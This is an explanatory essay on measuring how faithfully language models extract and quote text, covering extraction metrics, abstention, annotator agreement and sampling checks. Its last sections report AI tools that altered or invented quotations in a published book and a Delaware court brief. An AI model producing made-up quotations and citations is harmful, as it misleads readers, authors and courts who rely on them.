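### How often exact extracts mislead

Zhang, Wan and Bansal (2022), in *Extractive is not Faithful*, had people check 1,600 extractive summaries of news articles. Sixteen systems had each summarised the same 100 articles. The annotators found at least one of five problems in 30.3% of the summaries:

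| Problem | Example | Share of summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Missing reference | "He" appears, but the summary doesn't make clear who he is | 15.4% |
| Missing context | A sentence begins with "But" and the statement it contrasts with is absent | 10.7% |
| Other misleading selection | The choice of sentences gives a wrong impression | 4.9% |
| Wrong reference | "That" points to a different statement than in the article | 3.9% |
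| False connection | Two extracts seem to belong together but do not | 1.1% |

In one summary about Mount Everest, "More than 200 climbers have died" comes just before "to clean up the trash". Readers would think the climbers had died collecting trash, but according to the article they died trying to climb the mountain.

Most of the problems would confuse readers rather than misinform them. Wrong references and false connections, which add claims that aren't in the article, affected at most 81 summaries (5%). The systems were built only to select text, so these rates may not apply to current chat models.

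The program that always took an article's first three sentences caused the fewest problems, because an opening usually makes sense on its own. Some language models also tend to select early sentences, which could make their extracts easier to follow, even if less complete. The two systems that chose text to maximise ROUGE caused the most problems.

ROUGE did not help find the problems either, as its correlation with the number of problems was close to zero. A program that traced what each pronoun referred to was better at finding wrong references. It flagged 32 summaries, 28 of them correctly, but missed more than half of the cases people had found.

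### Precision, recall and F1

Researchers usually score selection by comparing the returned words with gold spans, the passages that human annotators marked as correct. They match words by position, so a "the" in one sentence doesn't match a "the" in another.

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{returned words inside gold spans}}{\text{all returned words}} \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{\text{returned words inside gold spans}}{\text{all words in gold spans}}$$

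Precision falls when a system returns too much, and recall falls when it returns too little. The F1 score combines them and is high only if both are high:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

For the question about the bridge's capacity, suppose the gold span consists of the third and fourth sentences.

| Returned text | Precision | Recall | F1 | Gold span complete? |
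|---|---|---|---|---|
| Third sentence only | 1.00 | 0.62 | 0.76 | No |
| Third and fourth sentences | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | Yes |
| Whole passage | 0.51 | 1.00 | 0.68 | Yes |

The dangerous extract gets a higher F1 score than the whole passage, even though the whole passage would only take the user a few more seconds to read. F1 weights every word equally, so a word in a vital condition counts no more than a word of padding.

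In their test on contracts, Liu and colleagues avoid this problem by counting an answer as correct only if it covers the whole gold span. But their F1 score then doesn't penalize extra text around the right clause. A model that returned the entire contract every time would be right on the 30% of questions that have a matching clause and wrong on the rest. Its precision would be 0.30, its recall 1.00 and its F1 score 0.46. Nine of the 19 models and settings they tested scored lower.

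Liu and colleagues therefore also report the Jaccard similarity between each answer and the gold span, which would be close to zero if a model returned the whole contract. GPT-4.1 mini had the highest F1 score (0.64), but Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest Jaccard similarity (0.51), with an F1 score of only 0.50.

### Scoring whole spans

A stricter method counts a returned span as correct only if it starts and ends exactly where a gold span does. This works for names and dates, which have clear boundaries, but it can be too harsh for longer passages.

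Recski and colleagues illustrate this with a text of 100 characters. It contains two gold spans of 45 characters each, with 10 irrelevant characters between them. A system returns all 100 characters as one span. The common measures give very different results:

- **Span-level precision and recall** are both 0, because the returned span doesn't have the same boundaries as either gold span.
- **Word-level precision** is 0.9 and **word-level recall** is 1.0, if words are spread evenly over the characters.
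- **Containment**, the share of the returned span that lies inside gold text, is 0.9 if both gold spans count together. Against either one alone, it is 0.45.
- **Gold-span coverage**, the share of a gold span that the system returned, is 1.0 for both gold spans.

A report should therefore state how it calculates containment. Recski and colleagues define it as the share of the returned span that "a gold span" covers, which suggests 0.45 for the example, but they report 0.9. If a span needs a containment of 0.8 to pass, whether this one passes depends on which calculation is used.

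### When nothing is relevant

Researchers call it abstention when a system returns nothing. To test whether a system abstains when it should, they include questions that have no gold span and calculate how often it answers anyway:

$$\text{false-positive rate} = \frac{\text{questions with no gold span that receive an answer}}{\text{all questions with no gold span}}$$

*Abstention Errors and Segment Support in CUAD* reports that an older extraction model returned text for 1,335 of 2,938 such questions (45.4%). These unnecessary answers made up 64% of all the passages it returned. The model's settings favoured finding as many clauses as possible, and it found 82% of the gold spans.

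A system can achieve a low false-positive rate by never answering, so that rate is not enough on its own. For clauses on source code escrow, the same model returned nothing for any of the 102 contracts. Its false-positive rate was 0%, but it missed all five gold spans.

Liu and colleagues measured how often models made the opposite error of answering "no related clause" when the contract has one. Gemini 2.5 Pro did this about 1% of the time, GPT-4.1 7% and Qwen3 8B 25%.

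### The ACL-Verbatim benchmark

In May 2026, Recski and colleagues published a benchmark that tests whether models select the right text and abstain when there is none. It pairs each of 20 queries with five passages from research papers. Of the 100 passages, 47 contain relevant text, marked as 78 gold spans, and the other 53 are irrelevant.

The researchers compared their 150-million-parameter classifier with much larger language models. They gave some of the models a second prompt that asked for complete supporting passages. The table shows percentages for some of the systems.

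| System | Precision | Recall | F1 | Gold spans covered in full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier | 65.4 | 45.4 | 53.6 | 35.9 |
| GLM-5 | 44.5 | 53.8 | 48.7 | 20.5 |
| Mistral Small | 40.4 | 56.0 | 46.9 | 17.9 |
| Mistral Small, complete passages | 34.2 | 73.0 | 46.6 | 48.7 |
| Nemotron 120B, complete passages | 30.2 | 62.7 | 40.7 | 59.0 |

The classifier has the highest F1 score because it returns much less irrelevant text. Nemotron has the lowest F1 score in the table, but it returned the most gold spans in full. A user who needs to see every condition might prefer Nemotron, despite the extra reading.

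Asking Mistral Small for complete passages hardly changed its F1 score, but it nearly tripled the share of gold spans that the model covered in full. Anyone who looked only at F1 would miss this change.

Of the 100 passages, 53 were irrelevant. The classifier returned nothing for 60, so it must have missed at least seven relevant ones. Mistral Small, when asked for complete passages, returned nothing for 35, so it must have taken text from at least 18 irrelevant ones.

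Irrelevant passages can be hard to recognise because they are often on the right topic. One query was for the number of downsampled training examples in hate speech detection. A retrieved passage described a hate speech dataset in detail, with many figures, but did not mention downsampling. Four of the systems still extracted text from it.

The classifier's 4.9-point lead over GLM-5 is uncertain. With only 20 queries, a few unusual ones could change the ranking. The researchers also tried four probability thresholds for the classifier on the benchmark itself and reported the best result. With a threshold of 0.5 instead of 0.2, the classifier's F1 score is 49.3, barely above GLM-5's 48.7.

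The gold spans are uncertain too, because the researchers did not measure how well the annotators agreed. It is therefore unclear how a second person would have scored on the same task.

### How marking too much inflates recall

*LLMs as Assessors* (Saha, Mitra and Dutta, 2026) tested selection on a much larger scale. It used two collections of Wikipedia articles, from 2009 and 2010, in which people had highlighted all the text relevant to a query and nothing else. Language models had to extract the same text after seeing six examples.

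Llama 3.1 8B often returned far too much text. With one set of examples, it extracted more than half of the article in 81% of the 4,858 cases from 2009. Its recall was 0.71, but its precision was only 0.52. Returning every article in full would give a recall of 1.0 without selecting anything, so a benchmark should also report the precision and F1 score of that strategy.

GPT-4.1 mini was more precise, but its results depended on the examples in the prompt. With very short example articles, its precision on the 2009 articles was 0.62 and its recall was 0.72. With longer examples, precision fell to 0.58 and recall rose to 0.81. The F1 score barely changed, from 0.66 to 0.67.

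The model also had more trouble when the relevant text was scattered. In the 2009 collection, its precision was 0.62 for articles with one relevant passage and 0.50 for articles with several. Precision also tended to be low when only a small part of a long article was relevant, partly because a model that returns too much text loses more precision when there is less relevant text to find.

Copying itself was a smaller problem. In the 2009 articles, 70% of GPT-4.1 mini's outputs had fewer than ten characters that the researchers couldn't match to the article. However, their matching method allowed gaps, so it could have missed deleted words.

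Every article in this test contained relevant text, but in 19 to 340 of the 4,858 cases from 2009, depending on the examples, GPT-4.1 mini replied that there was no relevant information. Saha and colleagues did not penalise these replies, so the scores make the model look slightly better than it was.

In a separate test, the models only had to judge whether a whole article was relevant. For the 2009 collection, Llama accepted 90% of the relevant articles but rejected only 30% of the irrelevant ones that search systems had ranked highest. GPT-4.1 mini accepted 61% of the relevant articles and rejected 78% of the irrelevant ones. Neither model reliably decided when to return nothing.

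### How far human disagreement limits a score

People often disagree about which words to select. For *Can LLMs extract human-like fine-grained evidence for evidence-based fact-checking?* (2025), Jarolím, Fajčík and Makaiová asked two people to highlight the smallest part of a text that supported a claim. Across 186 Czech and Slovak examples, the average F1 score between the two sets of highlights was 48 out of 100.

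Two language models scored 55 and 56 against one of the sets, higher than the people scored against each other. This doesn't show that the models were better at the task, because the researchers left out every case in which a model failed to return a valid answer, and those cases may have been harder. *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (2026) found the opposite for marking translation errors, where people agreed with each other significantly better than models agreed with people.

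It might seem that no system can score higher than people score against each other. Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022), in *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*, used simulations to challenge this assumption. A simple calculation shows why it can fail. Suppose two annotators each label 80% of sentences correctly as relevant or irrelevant, and their errors are independent. They agree when both are right or both are wrong:

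$$0.8 \times 0.8 + 0.2 \times 0.2 = 0.68$$

A perfect system would agree with either annotator 80% of the time, well above their 68% agreement with each other. If the gold labels came from a majority vote of three such annotators, a perfect system would match about 90% of those labels.

This calculation assumes that each sentence has one correct label. If two lawyers want different amounts of context, both can be right, and no single extract will match both choices. More annotators would show how common each preference is, but would not remove the disagreement.

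One solution is to accept several correct answers. Dasigi, Lo and colleagues (2021), in *A Dataset of Information-Seeking Questions and Answers Anchored in Research Papers*, compare a system's choice of evidence with each annotator's and keep the best score. The annotators scored 71.6 against each other by a similar method. This score is not comparable with the 48 in the Czech and Slovak study, because these annotators mostly selected whole paragraphs and so rarely had to decide where a span should end. They agreed 90% of the time on whether a paper answered the question.

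Another solution is to separate necessary text from useful context. *A Dataset for Addressing Patient's Information Needs* (Soni and Demner-Fushman, 2025) labels each sentence in a medical record as essential, supplementary or not relevant to a patient's question. Clinicians who reviewed the first labels kept 2,653 of 3,450 (77%), and their most common change was from essential to supplementary. They could see the existing labels, so people working independently would probably have disagreed more often.

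This distinction can greatly affect a system's score. *HealthNLP_Retrievers at ArchEHR-QA 2026* (2026) describes a system for selecting such sentences. The same output had a precision of 58.4% by a strict standard and 75.7% by a lenient one, and the researchers attribute the gap to sentences that were relevant but not essential.

For exact extraction, a sensible test would fail any selection that omits essential text and would not penalise useful context. In the bridge example, the third and fourth sentences are essential to the question about weight, and the sentence about the rusted cables is useful context. Selecting only the third sentence would then fail, while selecting the last three would pass. Two people should label a sample independently, so readers can compare the system's score with how well the two people agree.

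## How far extracted text can be relied on

Once a program has found a quotation word for word in the source text, the reader does not need to check whether a model changed the wording. The reader still has to judge whether the passage answers the question and whether the surrounding text changes its meaning, and the source may be wrong.

Despite this saving, a set of quotations is often less convenient than an answer written for the question. Worledge and colleagues measured both the saving and the loss of convenience in 2024.

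### From quotation to free writing

Their five-point scale describes how a sentence *u* in the answer relates to the quotations *Q* it cites. The examples in the table use the last two sentences of the invented bridge report from the previous section.

| Type of answer | Relation | Example | What the reader has to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extractive | *u* is the quotation | The bridge can safely carry buses and lorries of up to 40 tonnes. This applies only with new cables in place. | The context |
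| Quoted | *Q* ⇔ *u*, with *Q* in quotation marks | The bridge can carry "buses and lorries of up to 40 tonnes", but "only with new cables in place". | The context and the linking words |
| Paraphrased | *Q* ⇔ *u* | Once it has new cables, and not before, the bridge can safely take buses and lorries weighing 40 tonnes or less. | Every detail |
| Entailed | *Q* ⇒ *u* | With new cables, the bridge could safely carry a 30-tonne lorry. | Every detail and the reasoning |
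| Abstractive | *Q* ⇒ the cited part of *u* | With new cables, the bridge could safely carry a 30-tonne lorry, which is enough for local deliveries. | All of this, plus a claim with no source |

The double arrow means the sentence and its quotations convey the same information. The single arrow means the quotations support the sentence, but the sentence may leave out some of their content.

In a quoted answer, the model writes the words around the quotation, and these can reverse its meaning even when the quotation is exact. Suppose a report rejects the claim that "the bridge needs no repairs before 2030". An answer could quote those words exactly but say that the report "concludes" this. Worledge and colleagues exclude such misuse in their definition, but a program that matches text can't detect it.

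In the experiment, GPT-4 answered questions using word-for-word quotations from supplied excerpts. The researchers generated each answer ten times and kept the one with the fewest unquoted words. Quotations made up 82% of the words in these answers and averaged 14.5 words each. GPT-4 then rewrote the answers to produce the paraphrased, entailed and abstractive versions. People evaluated the answers to web searches, requests for simpler language, multi-step reasoning problems, and medical questions.

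More abstractive answers seemed up to 200% more useful, but the share of properly cited sentences fell by as much as 50%, and people took up to three times as long to check the cited information. These are the largest differences in the study, so a typical user would notice a smaller change.

Part of the fall in citation quality may come from how the citations were chosen. A program found citations for the quoted answers by matching text, while a prompted model chose them for the rewritten answers. The usefulness ratings measure how helpful an answer seemed, not whether it was right.

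The systems in the study are now old. The finding on checking time is the most likely to still hold, because checking time depends on what the reader has to compare rather than on how good the model is. The finding also fits the study's survey of 200 people, in which those who had used both search engines and language models preferred search engines for high-stakes questions, partly because they could see where the information came from.

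### Extracting first, then summarising

A possible compromise is to have a model extract the important sentences and then write a summary based on them. Zhang and colleagues tested this in their 2023 study of ChatGPT. When the model wrote the summary, it had both the document and its extract in context.

The summaries were scored with FactCC and QuestEval, two automatic measures of factual consistency. FactCC is a classifier trained to detect whether a statement agrees with a document. QuestEval generates questions and compares the answers found in the summary with those found in the document.

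| Documents | FactCC, summary only | FactCC, extract first | QuestEval, summary only | QuestEval, extract first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit | 9.5 | 60.4 | 40.8 | 49.5 |
| XSum | 5.4 | 55.7 | 46.1 | 53.3 |
| PubMed | 8.4 | 26.4 | 42.8 | 44.3 |
| CNN/DailyMail | 6.4 | 51.7 | 45.3 | 51.7 |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that extracting first greatly reduces invented content. FactCC scores rose by 18 to 51 points, but QuestEval scores rose by only 1.5 to 8.7 points.

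One explanation is that FactCC gives copied text higher scores. Its developers trained it on sentences from news articles. The consistent examples were original sentences or machine-made paraphrases, and the inconsistent ones contained inserted errors, such as a swapped name or an added "not". A summary that reuses a document's sentences closely resembles the consistent examples, but an accurate summary that merges facts from five sentences resembles neither kind, so the classifier could easily misjudge it.

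The very low starting scores support the same conclusion. Taken literally, they would mean that more than nine in ten of ChatGPT's ordinary summaries disagreed with their documents. That is hard to believe, and Zhang and colleagues did not have people check this.

ChatGPT was also given extracts that a program had selected using the reference summaries. These extracts had higher ROUGE scores than ChatGPT's own, but using them changed the FactCC scores by no more than about two points. The FactCC score therefore seems to depend more on having some extract to follow than on which sentences it contains.

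The improvement may still be real, because copying prevents some errors. A summary that copies more can therefore score higher and also be more accurate. To test this, a researcher could have people count the errors in summaries from both methods that have similar fragment coverage and density. If the summaries based on extracts still had fewer errors, the extraction step would be reducing errors in some way other than by encouraging the model to copy.

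Extraction may also lower quality more than the paper suggests. In its comparison, ordinary summaries of XSum articles have a G-EVAL rating of 2.67, which drops to 2.28 with extraction. But in the paper's main results, 2.67 is the rating for ChatGPT's *extracts*, and the rating for its ordinary summaries is 3.47. If the main results are right, extracting first lowered the rating by more than a point. The CNN/DailyMail baseline has the same problem, and with the corrected figure, an apparent gain of 0.26 shrinks to 0.04.

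The second step is little use to someone who needs exact text. It can make an extract easier to read, but it gives the model another chance to change the wording, and the reader can no longer check the extract with a simple text search.

### From an error rate to a batch

Errors add up over a batch of quotations as they do over the tokens of a long passage. If a model copies each quotation exactly with probability *p*, and errors are independent, the probability that all *n* quotations are exact is:

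$$P(\text{all exact}) = p^n$$

| Exact per quotation | 10 quotations | 50 quotations | 200 quotations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 8% | less than 0.1% |
| 99% | 90% | 60% | 13% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 95% | 82% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99.5% | 98% |

If 99% of quotations are copied exactly, about 40% of reports with 50 quotations would contain at least one that isn't exact. In the test on clinical guidelines, Claude Opus 5 copied 99.5% exactly, and at that rate about 22% of such reports would contain an error.

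A program can check or supply the wording of extracts, so the way errors accumulate across a report matters more for errors that a program can't find. If 5% of exact extracts mislead because of what they leave out, only 8% of reports with 50 extracts would contain no misleading ones.

### What a clean sample proves

People can rarely check every extract in a large collection for context, so they check a sample. If the true error rate is *ε*, the chance of finding no errors in *n* independent checks is (1 − *ε*)*ⁿ*. Setting this chance to 5% gives the highest error rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean sample:

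$$\varepsilon_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If there are no errors in 300 checks, the 95% upper confidence limit on the error rate is about 1%. If the true rate were 1% or higher, a sample of 300 would be free of errors at most one time in twenty. With no errors in 100 checks, the limit is about 3%, and with none in 30, it is nearly 10%. A single error in 300 checks raises the limit to about 1.6%.

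A 1% limit on the error rate may still be too high. As the table shows, at an error rate of 1%, only 60% of reports with 50 quotations are free of errors. To be confident that 95% of such reports are free of errors, a researcher would need to show that the error rate is about 0.1% or less, which would take roughly 2,900 checks without an error.

The formula also assumes that each check provides new information, but checks on quotations from the same document often don't. If a scanned page is damaged, every quotation from it may fail. If a contract contains two nearly identical sections, a model may confuse them repeatedly.

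Statisticians allow for this by reducing the sample to an effective size. If the sample contains *m* quotations from each document, and *ρ* is the correlation between errors in the same document, then:

$$n_{\text{effective}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m - 1)\rho}$$

A *ρ* of 0 means that errors are independent, and a *ρ* of 1 means that a document's quotations are either all correct or all wrong. The table shows what 300 error-free checks would establish.

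| How the 300 quotations were chosen | *ρ* | Effective size | Highest plausible error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 from each of 300 documents | any | 300 | 1.0% |
| 3 from each of 100 documents | 0.2 | 214 | 1.4% |
| 30 from each of 10 documents | 0.2 | 44 | 6.6% |
| 30 from each of 10 documents | 1 | 10 | 26% |

In the last row, the reviewer has effectively checked ten documents rather than 300 quotations. The reviewer can't estimate *ρ* from a sample without errors, because there are no errors to compare, and so has to estimate it from earlier failures or spread the sample over many documents as a precaution.

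Clustering also changes the odds for a report based on one document, which makes the average error rate a poor guide to the worst report. If 2% of documents cause errors, and half of the quotations from each of those documents are wrong, the average error rate is still 1%. But 98% of the reports now have no wrong quotations, instead of 60%, while each of the others has about 25 wrong quotations out of 50.

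### The quotations in *The Future of Truth*

In May 2026, Steven Rosenbaum published *The Future of Truth*, a book about how AI affects what people believe. Soon afterwards, the *New York Times* reported that the book contained quotations made up by AI. In *I wrote The Future of Truth and then found to my alarm*, Rosenbaum (2026) counts 26 quotations that did not hold up.

Rosenbaum had used AI to organise research, summarise documents and refine the language. By this account, some of the quotations changed during editing, when AI "fixed" them. In those cases, the model's input probably included the quotation, as part of the manuscript, but not necessarily the interview or article it came from. Since the task was to improve the prose, altering a clumsy sentence inside quotation marks would have seemed to be part of it.

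A quotation attributed to the journalist Kara Swisher is different, because Swisher never said it. The model may have written it from memory or turned a summary of Swisher's views into direct speech. Rosenbaum does not explain how each of the 26 arose, so it is unclear how many came from editing and how many had no source. Rosenbaum's account is also partly a defence of the book.

Altered quotations and invented quotations need different checks. A program could have caught altered quotations by comparing the text inside quotation marks before and after each round of AI editing and flagging every difference. This would not have caught the Swisher quotation if it was already in the manuscript, because an invented quotation can survive editing unchanged. The only reliable way to catch invented quotations is to trace each quotation to a recording, a transcript or a published page, and to remove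 any that can't be traced.

Rosenbaum recalls that, in five rounds of editing with more than 4,000 tracked changes, the team caught obvious errors such as dead links and false reference numbers but missed some false quotations because they read well. An editor cannot tell from the manuscript alone whether a plausible quotation is real.

A small random check would probably have found the problem. The book has more than 400 citations. If it had 400 quotations, 26 of them unsound, tracing 45 at random would have had about a 95% chance of finding at least one of the unsound ones. But it would have found only about three on average, so the right response to the first failure would have been to check all the other quotations.

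### The brief in *Leiske v. Kidd*

In January 2026, the plaintiffs' lawyers in *Leiske v. Kidd* filed a brief in the Delaware Court of Chancery. Five days later, the defendants reported that it contained invented citations, quotations and statements of law. The plaintiffs' lawyers admitted that they had used a generative AI tool to revise the brief and had not verified its citations.

They filed a corrected version the next day. In *Kevin Leiske et al. v. Robert Gregory Kidd et al*, the judge (Will, 2026) found that it removed the quotation marks around the false statements but kept the statements. For example, the corrected brief still cited a 2002 decision for the principle that people who manage a company usually share its financial interests. That decision concerns the use of company money for personal benefit and does not contain the principle.

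The tool was Perplexity Enterprise, an AI search product the firm was testing (Brinsa, *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case*, 2026). The attorney who signed the brief chaired the firm's AI subcommittee and used the tool to help draft and condense arguments, but left the citations to a junior attorney and a paralegal. The court fined the attorney $2,500 in November but did not penalise the firm (Bureau of AI, *Delaware Chancery Court fined a Richards Layton & Finger attorney $2,500*, 2026).

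It is less clear what text the tool had to work from. It had at least part of the brief, since it was used to revise it. The tool is a search product, so it could also have retrieved the cited decisions, but neither Will's order of July 2026 nor Brinsa's account establishes that it did. The false quotations could have come from the tool's memory, from a poor summary in a search result, or from the tool shortening a lawyer's description of a case and putting the result in quotation marks.

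Anyone who had opened each cited decision and searched for the quoted words would have found that they weren't there. The judge had done this in an earlier case. In April 2025, the Delaware Court of Chancery (2025) looked for a sentence that a motion attributed to a particular decision, and could not find it there or in any other case. The decision was real but dealt with a request for an arrest warrant, so confirming that a cited case exists is not enough to verify a quotation from it.

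Removing the quotation marks made the errors harder to find. A text search can expose a false quotation, but someone has to read the decision to catch a false description. On the scale that Worledge and colleagues use, the lawyers had moved the statements from the quick-to-check end to the slow-to-check end without making them any better supported.

The brief and the book show that errors can enter a quotation at any point before publication, even after someone has checked it. They provide little evidence of how well models follow instructions to copy text verbatim. In both cases, people used AI to work on prose that contained quotations, and nobody appears to have supplied the original sources and asked for exact passages.

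### What to require for each use

In search and triage, extracts only help someone decide which documents to read, so small changes in wording matter little as long as each extract links to its place in the document. Missing passages are a more serious problem, because readers won't open a document if the system extracts nothing from it.

People should test an extraction system on relevant passages they have already found. If it finds all of 59 such passages, each from a different document, its miss rate is probably below 5%. People should also read a random sample of the documents it rejected. If a sample of 300 contains nothing relevant, up to 1% of all the rejected documents could still be relevant, which would be 100 documents if the system rejected 10,000.

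Researchers who study interviews or reports often code them, which means labeling passages by topic, and then count or compare the labels. If a language model selects the passages, a program should check every stored quotation against the text and save its position so that other researchers can find it. The main remaining risk is that the model selects passages better in some documents than in others.

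Suppose that parents and practitioners each make 20 complaints in a set of interviews, and that the parents' interviews are long and the practitioners' are short. If the model finds 60% of the complaints in long interviews and 90% in short ones, the results will show 12 complaints by parents and 18 by practitioners. The comparison will be wrong even if every quotation is exact. Researchers should spread their hand-coded sample over many documents and report the model's precision and recall separately for each group they compare.

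A person should open the original source of every quotation that will be published or filed in court, confirm the wording and read the surrounding text. Checking only a sample is not enough, because one false quotation can discredit a book or lead to a fine. At three minutes each, checking 50 quotations takes two and a half hours.

The author has to check quotations against the original source, because an earlier draft may already contain the error, and has to do so after the last edit. If an AI tool edits the text later, a program should confirm that nothing inside quotation marks has changed. If a quotation doesn't match, the author should go back to the source and correct the claim it supports, or delete both.

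In court, the person who signs a filing is responsible for this work. Will accepts that lawyers may use generative AI if they carefully verify the output, but says they can't meet their duty to the court by relying on a paralegal or a program. Lawyers should also keep a record of which passages a tool drafted or edited. Brinsa describes a federal prosecutor who blamed fabricated quotations on a draft filed by mistake, without disclosing that they came from an AI platform. Justice Department investigators found that the prosecutor knowingly violated the duty to be honest with the court.
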